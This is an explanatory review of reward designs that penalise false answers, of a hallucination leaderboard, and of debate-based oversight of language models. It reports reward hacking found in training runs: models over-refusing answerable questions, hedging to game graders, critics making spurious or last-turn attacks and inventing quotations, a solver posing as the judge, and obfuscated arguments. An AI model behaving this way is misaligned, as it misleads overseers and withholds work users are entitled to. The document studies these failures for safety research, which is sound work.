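KnowRL gave points for refusals. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which puts the threshold for answering at a 1/2 chance of being right. It trained models with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and used a language model to grade the answers. In one version the models received retrieved documents, and in the other they answered from memory. The table shows how the results on CRAG changed, with abstentions calculated by subtraction.

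| Model and setting | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, with documents | 48.8% → 56.6% | 43.5% → 19.4% | 7.7% → 24.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, from memory | 40.1% → 38.7% | 44.5% → 16.3% | 15.4% → 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, with documents | 49.0% → 50.4% | 38.4% → 17.3% | 12.6% → 32.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, from memory | 30.6% → 24.9% | 48.1% → 8.7% | 21.3% → 66.4% |

These results are much better than KnowRL's. The models got more questions right only when they had documents to read, which makes sense because a penalty can't supply missing facts. Even then, the penalty didn't cause the gain. When Wei and colleagues scored abstentions −1, the same as wrong answers, the Llama model with documents got 60.3% right and 39.5% wrong, and almost never abstained. Treating abstention as neutral instead lowered the share of right answers by 3.7 points and the share of wrong ones by about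 20.

GRPO turns the threshold into a comparison between samples, so abstaining becomes more likely only when wrong answers outnumber right ones. Suppose the model responds to a question four times, giving one right answer, two wrong answers and one abstention. The average reward is −0.25, so abstaining scores above average and becomes more likely, although the right answer gets a bigger boost. With two right answers, one wrong answer and one abstention, the average would be +0.25 and abstaining would become less likely.

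Wei and colleagues also tried other values for abstaining on the Llama model with documents:

| Points for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

As expected, models trained with higher thresholds gave fewer answers. Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.75 removed 6.1 points of right answers and 3.6 points of wrong ones. About 63% of the lost answers were therefore right, which is between the two thresholds, as it should be. Raising it from 0.25 to 0.50 removed 1.1 points of right answers and 7.5 points of wrong ones, so only about 13% of the lost answers were right. This is below both thresholds, so the model trained at 0.25 was apparently guessing too often even for its lenient reward. These percentages are rough because they compare separate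 training runs.

Wei and colleagues consider 0 the best value, but they measured success as right answers minus wrong ones, which is the same scoring rule as the neutral reward. If an abstention is worth half a point to the user, the third model scores 51.6 and the neutral one 49.2. The best reward therefore depends on how much an abstention is worth, which cannot be determined by experiment.

The models also remained overconfident on harder questions. On MuSiQue, which requires several steps of reasoning, the Llama model without documents got 8.2% right and 16.0% wrong. Only about a third of its attempts were right, well below the threshold of 1/2, so it would have scored higher by always abstaining. It still did much better than the untrained model, which got 64.7% wrong.

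When Ren and colleagues applied the TruthRL method to their own DeepSeek model, it answered 61.0% of SimpleQA questions wrongly and refused 37.7%, close to KnowRL's results. This suggests that KnowRL's milder effect is due more to the models and questions than to its higher threshold. A 7-billion-parameter model that can correctly answer one question in sixty has little to gain from any reward of this kind, except by learning to refuse.

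### Always answering, with a stated confidence

Another option is to let the model answer every question but make it report how likely it is to be right. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) calls its version reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). RLCR uses the combined reward from the previous section, one point for a right answer minus the Brier loss, which gives the model no reason to abstain.

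Damani and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question normally comes with two relevant paragraphs among several distractors. They removed one relevant paragraph from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model would often lack the information it needed.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
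| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Rewarded for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

RLCR almost eliminated calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy, but it led to slightly more false answers than the ordinary reward.

A small calibration error can also be less useful than it sounds. A model that attached "62% sure" to every answer would have almost no calibration error and a Brier loss of about 0.24, but its confidence wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to trust. RLCR's loss of 0.21 is only slightly better. If one right and one wrong RLCR answer are picked at random, the right one has the higher confidence about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Hiding low-confidence answers would remove some errors, but also many right answers.

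On six other sets of questions, the calibration error was 0.21 for the model trained with RLCR and 0.46 for the model rewarded only for right answers. An error of 0.21 is still a large gap between confidence and accuracy, as Damani and colleagues acknowledge. They also note that the RLCR model sometimes gives high confidence to answers that contradict each other.

### Refusing, hedging and retreating to safe claims

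Penalising false claims gives models new ways to score well without being more helpful. The best documented is refusing to answer, and models can learn to refuse many questions that they could have answered correctly. Wei and colleagues tested R-Tuning, which teaches a model to reply "I don't know" to training questions that it failed to answer in 256 attempts. Their R-Tuning model abstained on 91.3% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and got 2.4% right, compared with 83.0% for the original model. The model trained with TruthRL abstained on 2.7% and got 84.6% right.

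Crude grading can cause the same collapse in TruthRL. When Wei and colleagues replaced the model that graded training answers with a simple rule-based checker, the trained model abstained on about 96% of questions and got essentially none right. With a penalty of 1, even a model that knows every answer would lose points on average if the checker rejected more than half of its right answers. A rule that doesn't recognise different wordings could easily reject that many, though Wei and colleagues don't report the checker's error rate.

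FACTS Grounding, a Google DeepMind benchmark in which models answer from a supplied document, uses an eligibility check to discourage evasion. Judges first decide whether a response adequately addresses the request, and one that doesn't gets no credit, however accurate it is. This works well when the document contains the answer. If models had to answer from memory, an honest "I don't know" would get the same score under this check as an invented answer, so guessing would again raise a model's expected score.

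Rewarding abstention only when the model lacks the knowledge can make its results worse. Wei and colleagues gave +1 for abstaining on questions that the model had failed in all 256 attempts, and kept the usual reward for the rest. On CRAG, right answers minus wrong ones fell from 37.2 to 32.7 percentage points. The researchers attribute the drop to their list of unknown questions, which they made before training and which became outdated as the model improved.

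Hedging is harder to measure. Suppose a model writes "possibly 1912, though I can't be certain", and the grader marks this as right if 1912 is correct and as an abstention otherwise. The model can then guess without risking a penalty, and its expected score is p, the probability that the guess is correct, instead of 2p − 1. KnowRL and TruthRL place each response in one of three categories, so their tables would not show this habit. A grader could remove the incentive by scoring the suggested answer as if the model had stated it plainly. RLCR's solution is more informative because it turns the hedge into a number and penalises the model if that number is wrong.

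Retreating to safe claims is mostly a problem in long answers, where the main counter-measures so far are relevance terms and filters against obvious claims. A model can also pad its reasoning, even when its final answer is short. In one test, Ren and colleagues rewarded only format and the share of supported facts in the reasoning, and the DeepSeek model got 80.7% of SimpleQA questions wrong, compared with 74.0% when they rewarded format alone. They don't report whether the model filled its reasoning with easy facts, but rewarding supported facts evidently didn't reduce false answers.

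### How current models rank when errors cost points

The best-known test of this kind is *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. A right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one and a refusal earns nothing, as in TruthRL's reward. The total is scaled to run from −100 to 100.

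At the launch in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the most accurate models did not lead the ranking because they tended to guess. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes how Gemini 3 Pro Preview took first place soon afterwards with only 13 points, when just five models scored above zero. The model answered 54% of questions correctly. Its hallucination rate, which Artificial Analysis defines as the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't right, was 88%, so it got about 40% of all questions wrong and abstained on few.

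Scores have risen a lot since then. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the revised test from October 2026, had these leaders at the start of November:

| Rank | Right minus wrong | Accuracy | Lowest hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (54) | Claude Fable 5.1, max effort (68%) | Gemini 4 Argon (4%) |
| 2 | Claude Opus 5.5 (48) | Claude Fable 5.1, extra-high effort (67%) | Gemini 4 Carbon (11%) |
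| 3 | Claude Fable 5.1 (46) | Claude Opus 5.5 (66%) | Command A+ (14%) |

The new version drops questions that had become too easy. This lowered most models' scores, so the two versions aren't directly comparable. The improvement at the top is probably real, since the leading score rose from 13 to 54 on a harder set. The average difference between models' scores on the public and private questions is 0.2 points across 86 models, so it's unlikely that they did well by memorising the public ones.

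The ranking still depends on the penalty. Claude Fable 5.1's scores imply that it got about 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's imply about 59% right and 5% wrong, so it leads because it makes far fewer errors, although it lacks or withholds more of the correct answers. If the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about half a point, Claude Fable 5.1 would rank higher.

Gemini 4 Argon, by contrast, has by far the lowest hallucination rate but isn't among the top three on right minus wrong, so it can't have answered more than about half the questions correctly. The hallucination rate also groups partial answers with refusals rather than errors, so a vague, partly correct answer lowers it as much as an honest refusal does.

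## What do debaters learn when only the judge's verdict pays?

A penalty for false claims works only if the grader can recognise them, and graders often can't when the claim is part of a long proof or a technical argument. Debate training tries to solve this by having two copies of a model argue in front of a judge. The judge's verdict is the only reward, which gives each copy a reason to point out the other's errors.

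### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out the game in five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
5. One side's gain is the other's loss (the game is zero-sum), so each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

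The exchange is needed only for training. Once a model is in use, it can state its answer and stop there.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two debaters answering where someone should go on holiday. One says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to compare everything about the two places, because the debaters pick out the points that decide the question.

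In theory, debate lets a weak judge settle very hard questions. Suppose a debater gives a wrong count of the primes below a million. The opponent asks for separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If these add up to the false total, at least one of them must be false, so the opponent picks that half and asks the debater to split it again. After about 20 rounds, one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge never has to count anything, but the opponent must know at every step which half contains the error.

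Whether this carries over to ordinary arguments depends on whether it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues call their central claim. They treat this as an empirical question and report one small test. Two programs had the full image of a handwritten digit and took turns revealing pixels to a judge that had only those pixels. One program argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The table shows how often the honest side won.

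| Pixels revealed | Who moved first | Liar could change its digit | Liar had to commit to a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honest side | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | Liar | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 6 | Honest side | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | Liar | 81.5% | 90.4% |

With randomly chosen pixels, the judge identified the digit 48.2% of the time from four pixels and 59.4% from six. Irving and colleagues compare these figures with the last column, but in that column the judge chooses between two digits instead of ten. The third column is a fairer comparison, and its averages of 59.7% and 74.4% are still clearly higher.

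The test is also an easy case for honesty because neither side could lie about a pixel. Both sides used a search algorithm, so no debater was trained. Moving last gave an advantage of about 3 points when the liar had to commit and 14 to 17 points when it didn't.

### Honesty may not be the only stable outcome

If training by self-play settles, it tends to do so near a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. Irving and colleagues hope that both debaters try to tell the truth in every equilibrium of the game. They also worry that training might cycle instead of settling. Two honest debaters get no practice at exposing lies, so they may forget how, which would let lying win again for a while.

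The essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* raises a more basic doubt. It assumes that every bad argument has a "defeater", an explanation of what is wrong with it. Honesty is then an equilibrium, because an honest opponent would expose any lie. But true statements may have pseudo-defeaters, false objections that initially convince the judge. If opponents can successfully attack every statement, a debater facing a mixed group of them can't tell whether honest or dishonest statements are safer.

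The essay proposes scoring each turn separately to discourage bad replies. A debater earns 1 point for a reply that appears to defeat the previous statement and loses 2 points if its own statement appears to be defeated. A false reply therefore earns 1 point if it survives and loses 1 point overall if the opponent refutes it. This is the break-even rule with a penalty of 1, so a false reply is worth making only if it has more than an even chance of surviving. If the loss were 1 point instead of 2, a refuted reply would score 0 overall, and the debater would risk no points by trying a false one.

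These scores still depend on what the judge finds convincing. Suppose opponents find a convincing attack on 60% of false statements and 30% of true ones. True statements then survive 70% of the time and false ones 40%, so training favours true statements. If both debaters improve until they can defeat 95% of true statements and 95% of false ones, the reward no longer distinguishes true from false. No choice of points can fix this, because the points depend only on the judge's reactions. In a later edit, the essay concedes that it gives little reason to prefer its scoring over a zero-sum game. The remaining hope is that convincing lies, even if they always exist, are harder to find during training than honest replies.

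### Winning by quantity

A debater can also win by making more claims than its opponent has room to answer, a tactic called the Gish gallop. According to Scientific American's *Trump's 'Gish Gallop' Debate Tactic Comes from Creationists* (2024), Eugenie Scott of the National Center for Science Education coined the name in 1994, after the creationist Duane Gish. Gish confronted biologists with a rapid mixture of falsehoods, irrelevant points and selected facts, and they had only a few minutes to reply.

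Suppose each side has 150 words, and one side makes ten false claims of 15 words each. A rebuttal takes 45 words, because it has to repeat the claim, explain the error and give evidence. The other side has room to rebut only three of the claims, so seven go unanswered.

If the judge counts unanswered claims, the side with the false claims wins seven to nil. Raising the word limit for both sides widens the margin. With 300 words each, one side can make 20 claims and the other can rebut six, which leaves 14 unanswered. Equal word limits don't prevent this, since the limits in this example are already equal. The attack works whenever a claim takes fewer words to make than to refute.

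A judge that doesn't count unanswered claims may still be affected by how many there are. If each one independently has a 20% chance of winning the judge over, there is a 79% chance that at least one of seven will succeed.

American school debate has a related tactic called "spreading", from "speed" and "reading". Debaters talk as fast as they can to present more arguments than the other team can answer. It works because a judge can easily award a win on an unanswered argument. Spreading dominated the US school circuit in the 1990s, and some organisers later introduced formats meant to slow speakers down. Its defenders say it allows more depth, and the arguments need not be false. But it shows that people will adapt their speech to a score that rewards quantity.

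Irving and colleagues were aware of this problem, and in their game, unlike in school debate, a debater can win by exposing one flawed argument, however many the opponent has made. Under this rule, the first 45-word rebuttal would win the debate, and the other nine claims would only have given the opponent more claims to attack.

The judge has to apply the rule consistently, though. Irving and colleagues expect that people may find it unintuitive and keep believing an emotionally convincing point even after the debater is caught misleading them on another.

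The rule can also penalise honest answers too heavily. If an answer contains ten claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being true, there is a 40% chance that at least one is false. An opponent who finds the error wins, even if it hardly affects the conclusion. The rule therefore favours short answers. It also fits poorly with arguments that combine many pieces of weak evidence, where no single piece has to be right. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that a weak point is open to attack only if they have overstated it.

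### Errors that neither side can find

In a Gish gallop, the honest debater could refute any one of the claims but doesn't have room to refute them all. Another kind of argument defeats an honest debater who has plenty of room. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) describes "obfuscated arguments", which came up when people debated physics questions in front of human judges. Such an argument is long and reaches a false conclusion because a few of its steps are wrong. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are wrong.

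Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a number so large that nobody has factored it. An honest debater can use a standard test to prove that the number isn't prime, without finding its factors. A dishonest debater picks a value X and claims that the number has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which one could factor the number. They don't think this trick would fool a judge for long, because the two arguments look so different, but in their physics debates the dishonest arguments looked much like the honest ones.

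They also give a recipe in which the debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if its answer is wrong. The debater argues for the sub-claim, uses it to support the answer, and repeats the process many times. If the answer is wrong, the chance that ten independent sub-claims are all true is about one in a thousand. Some are therefore almost certainly false, but the debater never has to work out which.

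A judge learns very little from checking a few steps of a long argument. Suppose a dishonest argument has 200 steps and one of them is wrong. A judge who checks ten steps at random will find no error 95% of the time, compared with 100% of the time for an honest argument of the same length. To have a 90% chance of finding the flaw, the judge would have to check 180 steps, which leaves little need for a debate.

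If the judge lets an argument stand unless the opponent identifies an error, the dishonest argument usually wins. The judge could instead accept the objection that there must be an error somewhere, but a dishonest debater can make the same objection to any long honest argument. Barnes and Christiano found that honest arguments were often long. Two honest arguments about physics already had around 30 parts each when less than half of the argument had been written out. The largest disagreement between the debaters over any part was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. The judge would often have had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side.

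Looking inside the model may not solve this problem. Irving and colleagues suggest giving each debater access to the other's internal activations, which they expect would make intentional lies trivial to discover. But a debater who follows the recipe doesn't know where the error is, so the activations may not reveal it.

Barnes and Christiano had no solution to this problem in 2020. They concluded that a judge can trust a long argument only if random checking would probably find a flaw, either because the argument is small enough or because overturning it would take many errors. Their evidence comes from a small group of skilled people who were trying to break the system. It shows that people can make arguments with hard-to-find flaws about the physics questions studied, but not how readily a model would learn to make them from a judge's verdicts.

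### A training run on competition mathematics

Most experiments with debate have used models without training them to debate, or have assigned each debater a side. In 2026, Wells and colleagues trained debaters that could choose their own answers, using difficult problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems. A proposer wrote a solution, a critic attacked it, and a judge decided whether to accept the solution. In a longer version, the proposer replied to the critique, and the critic then gave a final response.

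Both debaters were Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an open model with 30 billion parameters. The judge, which training did not change, was either the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B or another copy of the Qwen model. Each training step used 512 debates, eight for each of 64 problems.

Wells and colleagues compared the two debate versions with two ways of training a proposer without a critic. In the first, called consultancy, the judge's verdict on the solution was the reward. In the second, the reward came from checking the solution against the known answer. They expected consultancy to do worst and the second method to do best.

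This happened with the weaker judge. The proposer's accuracy on problems outside the training set rose in every run, and both debate versions finished between consultancy and the answer key. With the stronger judge, all the runs finished close together. That judge could tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start, so a critic had little to add.

In the longer debates, however, the verdicts got worse while the solutions got better. After about 50 steps with the weaker judge, the share of correct verdicts dropped sharply, mainly because the judge rejected correct solutions. The same happened with the stronger judge, but the drop was slower and smaller.

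According to the transcripts, this happened because the critic learned to attack every solution with what Wells and colleagues call spurious critiques, repeating in harsh, emotional language that the solution was incomplete or failed to meet the standard of a proof. It also learned to say in its first turn that the solution appeared correct, then declare it wrong in its last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

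The reward explains both habits. The critic wins only if the judge rejects the solution, so when the solution is correct, the critic can win only with a spurious critique. Improving the proposer therefore increases the pressure on the critic to mislead, because more solutions are correct. If the share of correct solutions rises from 60% to 90%, the share of debates in which the critic has a real error to point out falls from 40% to 10%.

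In the original game, a debater could agree with a good answer, which Irving and colleagues considered an important advantage. Wells and colleagues chose a dedicated critic because two free debaters often gave essentially the same solution and then either agreed or argued about trivial details. Their design produces real disagreement, but the critic also objects when there is nothing to disagree about. They propose penalties for spurious critiques and simultaneous final statements, but have not yet shown that either works.

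These results are preliminary because the curves come from one random seed and one set of problems. Wells and colleagues also put more effort into improving the debate prompts than the consultancy prompts, which may account for some of debate's advantage. Accuracy rose under consultancy too, so only the gap between the two methods can be due to the critic. The evidence for spurious critiques is stronger, because they appeared with both judges and follow directly from the incentives.

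### Why the solutions could still improve

A proposer can learn even from a judge that rejects most correct solutions, because learning depends, as in GRPO, on whether correct solutions win more often than wrong ones to the same problem.

Suppose half of the solutions are correct. At first the judge accepts 90% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones, so 75% of its verdicts are right. After the critic learns to attack every solution, the judge accepts 20% of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones, so only 57.5% of its verdicts are right. A correct solution is now four times as likely to be accepted as a wrong one, so training still favours correct solutions.

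This can't continue indefinitely. If the judge rejects all eight solutions to a problem, they all get the same reward and the proposer learns nothing from that problem. This would happen about a third of the time at the example's acceptance rate of 12.5%, and 85% of the time at 2%. If the critic won every debate, the proposer would stop learning altogether.

### Is it necessary to train the critic?

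In 2026, Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies debate, tested the same kinds of debate by using best-of-N sampling to select high-scoring outputs instead of training models. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. A weaker open model then read the arguments and estimated the chance that each solution was right.

This makes it possible to optimise the proposer and the critic separately. Suppose the judge scores solution A at 0.9 and solution B at 0.7 when it sees no critique. After the most damaging critique of each, A drops to 0.3 and B to 0.6. A proposer that maximises the judge's score without a critique would choose A, but one that expects a strong critic would choose B.

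The main experiments used 28 problems drawn from programming tasks, formal mathematical proofs, and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. On the programming tasks, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made them more likely to win but less likely to be correct. When the judge also read a critique, selection raised accuracy, and a rebuttal raised it further. On the puzzles, selection by the judge's score alone raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points, and a rebuttal raised it further. On the proofs, a critique helped but a rebuttal lowered accuracy.

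Some of debate's benefit might come from using more text, so Arcadia Alignment let the proposer think at greater length, up to the length of the longest debate. Debate still outperformed this extra thinking on programming and puzzles, but did worse on proofs.

Choosing the most damaging critiques instead of ordinary ones made no significant difference to accuracy on any of the three sets. An ordinary critique seemed to provide most of the benefit. Given this result and the mathematics experiment, training a critic to win seems not worthwhile, since it had a visible downside and its benefit is unproven.

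That conclusion is still uncertain. With so few problems, the experiment couldn't have detected a small benefit, and Arcadia Alignment calls the question open. Best-of-N sampling also finds only critiques that the model already writes fairly often. Reinforcement learning can build up habits that were very rare at the start, such as praising a solution and then attacking it in the last turn. It can also find a single trick that works on every problem, whereas best-of-N sampling selects the best argument for each problem separately.

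An untrained critic stays the same while the proposer learns, so the proposer may eventually find errors that the critic never catches. Training both sides is supposed to prevent this. Arcadia Alignment suggests that a stronger critic might start to help only once the proposer has learned to exploit an ordinary one, and its experiments may not have reached that point.

Raising more objections sometimes hurt these critics. To save money, Arcadia Alignment had them write without thinking first, and they often claimed to have found several errors, withdrew those claims, and only then found a real error. By then, the judge was less likely to accept their claims. A judge that reads closely can therefore penalize a critic for making many bad objections, though these critics admitted their mistakes.

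### Does a dishonest critic matter if only the first answer is used?

Wells and colleagues suggest that the critic's dishonesty may be acceptable as long as the proposer's answers improve, since a developer can discard the critic after training. Their results partly support this, because accuracy kept rising while the verdicts deteriorated. If the aim is only to train a better solver of competition problems, such a critic does little harm until it wins nearly every debate.

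But the critic also determines which answers win. If it always criticizes solutions as incomplete, the proposer may learn to write longer solutions and insist that they are complete. In mathematics, the final answer still has to match the answer key, so a developer would notice if this made the answers less accurate. In a research report or a policy recommendation, the developer might mistake confident claims of completeness for real improvement.

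The critic may not be entirely discarded either. Irving and colleagues propose self-play, in which the same weights can play both roles, so the model that answers the user may be the one that learned to write spurious critiques. Whether the habit carries over to its answers is an open question. The risk is more direct if the developer later asks the model to review someone else's work, because a reviewer that condemns every solution doesn't help the developer decide which ones to trust.

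Wells and colleagues had the correct answers, so they could tell that the critic was misleading the judge. But debate is intended for questions whose answers nobody knows. On such questions, a developer would see only that the judge was accepting fewer answers. That could mean that the answers had got worse, that the critic had become better at finding real errors, or that it had learned to mislead the judge.

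## Which debate rules stop quantity from beating quality?

Developers often can't tell when a critic is misleading the judge, so the rules of the debate have to make misleading less rewarding. The simplest and best-tested rule is a word limit for the critic. It worked in a large training experiment on mathematics, but it can cut off sound objections as well as empty ones. Other rules deal with invented quotations, spurious attacks, unanswered last words and hidden flaws in long arguments, but most of them have little or no support from training so far.

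### An opponent with a word limit

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on difficult competition-style mathematics. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where a language model supplies the reward.) The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems, slightly more than the larger model at the start, but the larger model soon overtook it. The set-up imitates a developer using an older model to supervise a newer one.

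The same model played both the solver, which wrote a solution, and the critic, which attacked it. The judge then voted eight times on whether the solver's final answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share, so six favourable votes gave the solver 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The critic had a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and lost points in proportion to any excess. The solution and the critic's private reasoning had no such limit.

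| Source of the reward | Runs | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge after a critique | 4 | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers, but this was a gain of only 2.1 points. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak. They acknowledge this estimate is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

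The difference after the peak matters more. With the judge alone, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy levelled off near its peak, and the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as before. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy peaks, so a method that stays accurate is much more useful than one that has to be stopped at the right moment.

The critic kept the solver from learning some tricks. Without an opponent, the solver learned to add comments posing as the judge or as an approving critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's evaluations also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge was instructed to ignore persuasive language, but that evidently wasn't enough. In debate, the solver still took shortcuts and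 occasionally declared a problem flawed, but it didn't learn to impersonate the judge or critic.

Kenton and colleagues tried two ways of helping the judge without adding a critic, and neither worked. When the judge compared two solutions, the solver learned to exploit it faster. When the solver had to write in short numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and then fell further. Limiting length, at least in this form, therefore isn't enough by itself.

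Debate's stability is harder to interpret because the solver was trained more slowly in debate than in the other runs. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. After the same number of steps, the solver had therefore been under much less pressure to find the judge's weaknesses, and some of the decline may only have been postponed. However, accuracy reached a plateau about 40% of the way through training, and later versions of the two players showed no consistent advantage over earlier ones. A run without a critic but with equally slow updates would help show how much of the stability came from slower training.

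### Why the critic needs the limit

In preliminary experiments without a word limit, the critic's text grew much longer, and the critic won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues attribute this to the judge's preference for long critiques. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, add that accuracy collapsed. Neither account gives figures for these runs, so it is unclear how quickly this happened or how long the critiques became. The three limits in the main experiment gave similar results, so the length at which this problem starts must be above 150 words, at least for this judge.

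A word limit on critiques can work even though a claim still takes fewer words to make than to refute, because a short critique contains only a few objections for the judge to check. Suppose a baseless objection takes 15 words and has an independent 5% chance of convincing the judge. A critic with 100 words can make six such objections, with a 26% chance that at least one succeeds. With 1,000 words, the critic can make 66, and the chance rises to 97%.

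The word limit didn't make the critic honest. One set of instructions told it to confirm correct solutions and warned that misleading the judge would be a failure of its role. It often conceded early in training but rarely by the end, because it received almost no reward for conceding. It learned to point out steps the solver had skipped, but also to quibble about the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real. At 150 words it became more aggressive, using bold type and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated the game, though the solver's accuracy remained stable.

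Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the ideal critic to a defence lawyer who argues the client's case whether the client is guilty or innocent. Because they keep only the solver's first answer after training, they don't mind if the critic lies, as long as the answers are correct. But they admit their critic fell short of this ideal, because many of its critiques relied on capital letters and talk of catastrophic flaws.

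These results look better than those of Wells and colleagues, whose judge became less accurate as the critic learned to make spurious critiques. Kenton and colleagues point out that the earlier experiment used easier problems, on which the untrained model was already close to its best. In their own runs, about a quarter of the solutions were still wrong at the peak, so the critic had more real errors to find. This may explain part of the difference.

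Kenton and colleagues also disagree with Arcadia Alignment about whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment's best-of-N experiments suggested that an ordinary critic provides most of the benefit. But when Kenton and colleagues used a critic that didn't learn alongside the solver, the results were no better than with the judge alone, and sometimes worse. This fits the concern that a solver in training will become too capable for a fixed critic, and it makes training the critic look more worthwhile. But the evidence again comes from preliminary experiments without published figures.

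### What the limit costs

Some serious errors are easy to explain in 100 words. In one example, the solver minimised an expression by setting a certain sum to its supposed lowest value. The critic replied, in fewer than 100 words, that the sum could never take this value, because an equation that needed three positive solutions would then have only one real solution. The judge checked this and correctly rejected the answer.

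Other errors take more words to explain. If a research report relies on three studies that all used the same faulty data, a critic may have to describe each study, show where its data came from and explain why the fault changes the conclusion. A critic limited to 100 words might do better to attack a minor slip it can explain in one sentence. Kenton and colleagues recognise this drawback, but their experiment can't measure it well because they scored only the final answer to each problem.

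Kenton and colleagues fixed the solutions and rewarded the critic whenever the judge reached the right verdict, but the critic was still slow to learn how to convince the judge of the truth. The critic could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones, so lack of knowledge wasn't the main problem. The judge's verdicts may have been too hard to change, or too erratic for the critic to learn from, and longer arguments wouldn't necessarily help with either problem.

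### Marking genuine quotations

A length limit does not stop a debater from telling a short lie. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by removing its reasoning and restricting it to fewer than 50 words, the critic routinely invented quotations from the solution it was attacking. The judge was easily swayed, although a text search would have exposed the fake quotations.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), debaters argued about short stories that the judge couldn't read. A program compared every quotation with the story and marked it as genuine or invalid before the judge saw it. The paper adapted its instructions from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), which found that human and model judges became more accurate as the debaters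 got stronger.

Each question had a right answer and a tempting wrong one. In a debate, two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model each defended one answer. In consultancy, a single model argued unopposed for one of the answers, which was wrong half the time. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that Arnesen and colleagues had trained on human verdicts. The table shows the judge's accuracy on 433 questions, averaged over several stages of the debaters' training.

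| What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants separately, with the scores averaged | 72% |
| Two consultants in one transcript | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Training the debaters to win raised the judge's accuracy by 4 points, while training consultants to persuade the judge made no clear difference. The trained debaters also quoted nearly twice as many words from the story as they had before training. On questions the original debater would have answered wrongly, the judge still got 65.7% right, so it wasn't just adopting the debaters' opinion.

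It is hard to say how much of this is due to the marks, because every format used them. The comparison shows the benefit of hearing both sides when quotations are already reliable. The debaters' replies to each other seem to have contributed little, because the judge was just as accurate when each side spoke only once. The benefit probably came from seeing the evidence for both answers, rather than from one side exposing the other's mistakes.

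A genuine quotation can still mislead. One debate was about why a family in a story was travelling through space. One debater claimed they were missionaries and quoted a woman's plan to have as many babies as she liked. The other claimed they wanted to make money and quoted a grandfather's boast about his hundred-million-dollar fortune. Both passages were in the story, but neither gave a reason for the journey. Each debater still told the judge that its answer was explicitly stated.

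The check confirms that the quoted words exist, much as a database lookup confirms that a cited work exists. It doesn't show whether they support the conclusion, or whether the source retracts them in the next sentence. A debater could therefore fill a speech with genuine but irrelevant quotations, and its opponent would have to explain the context of each one.

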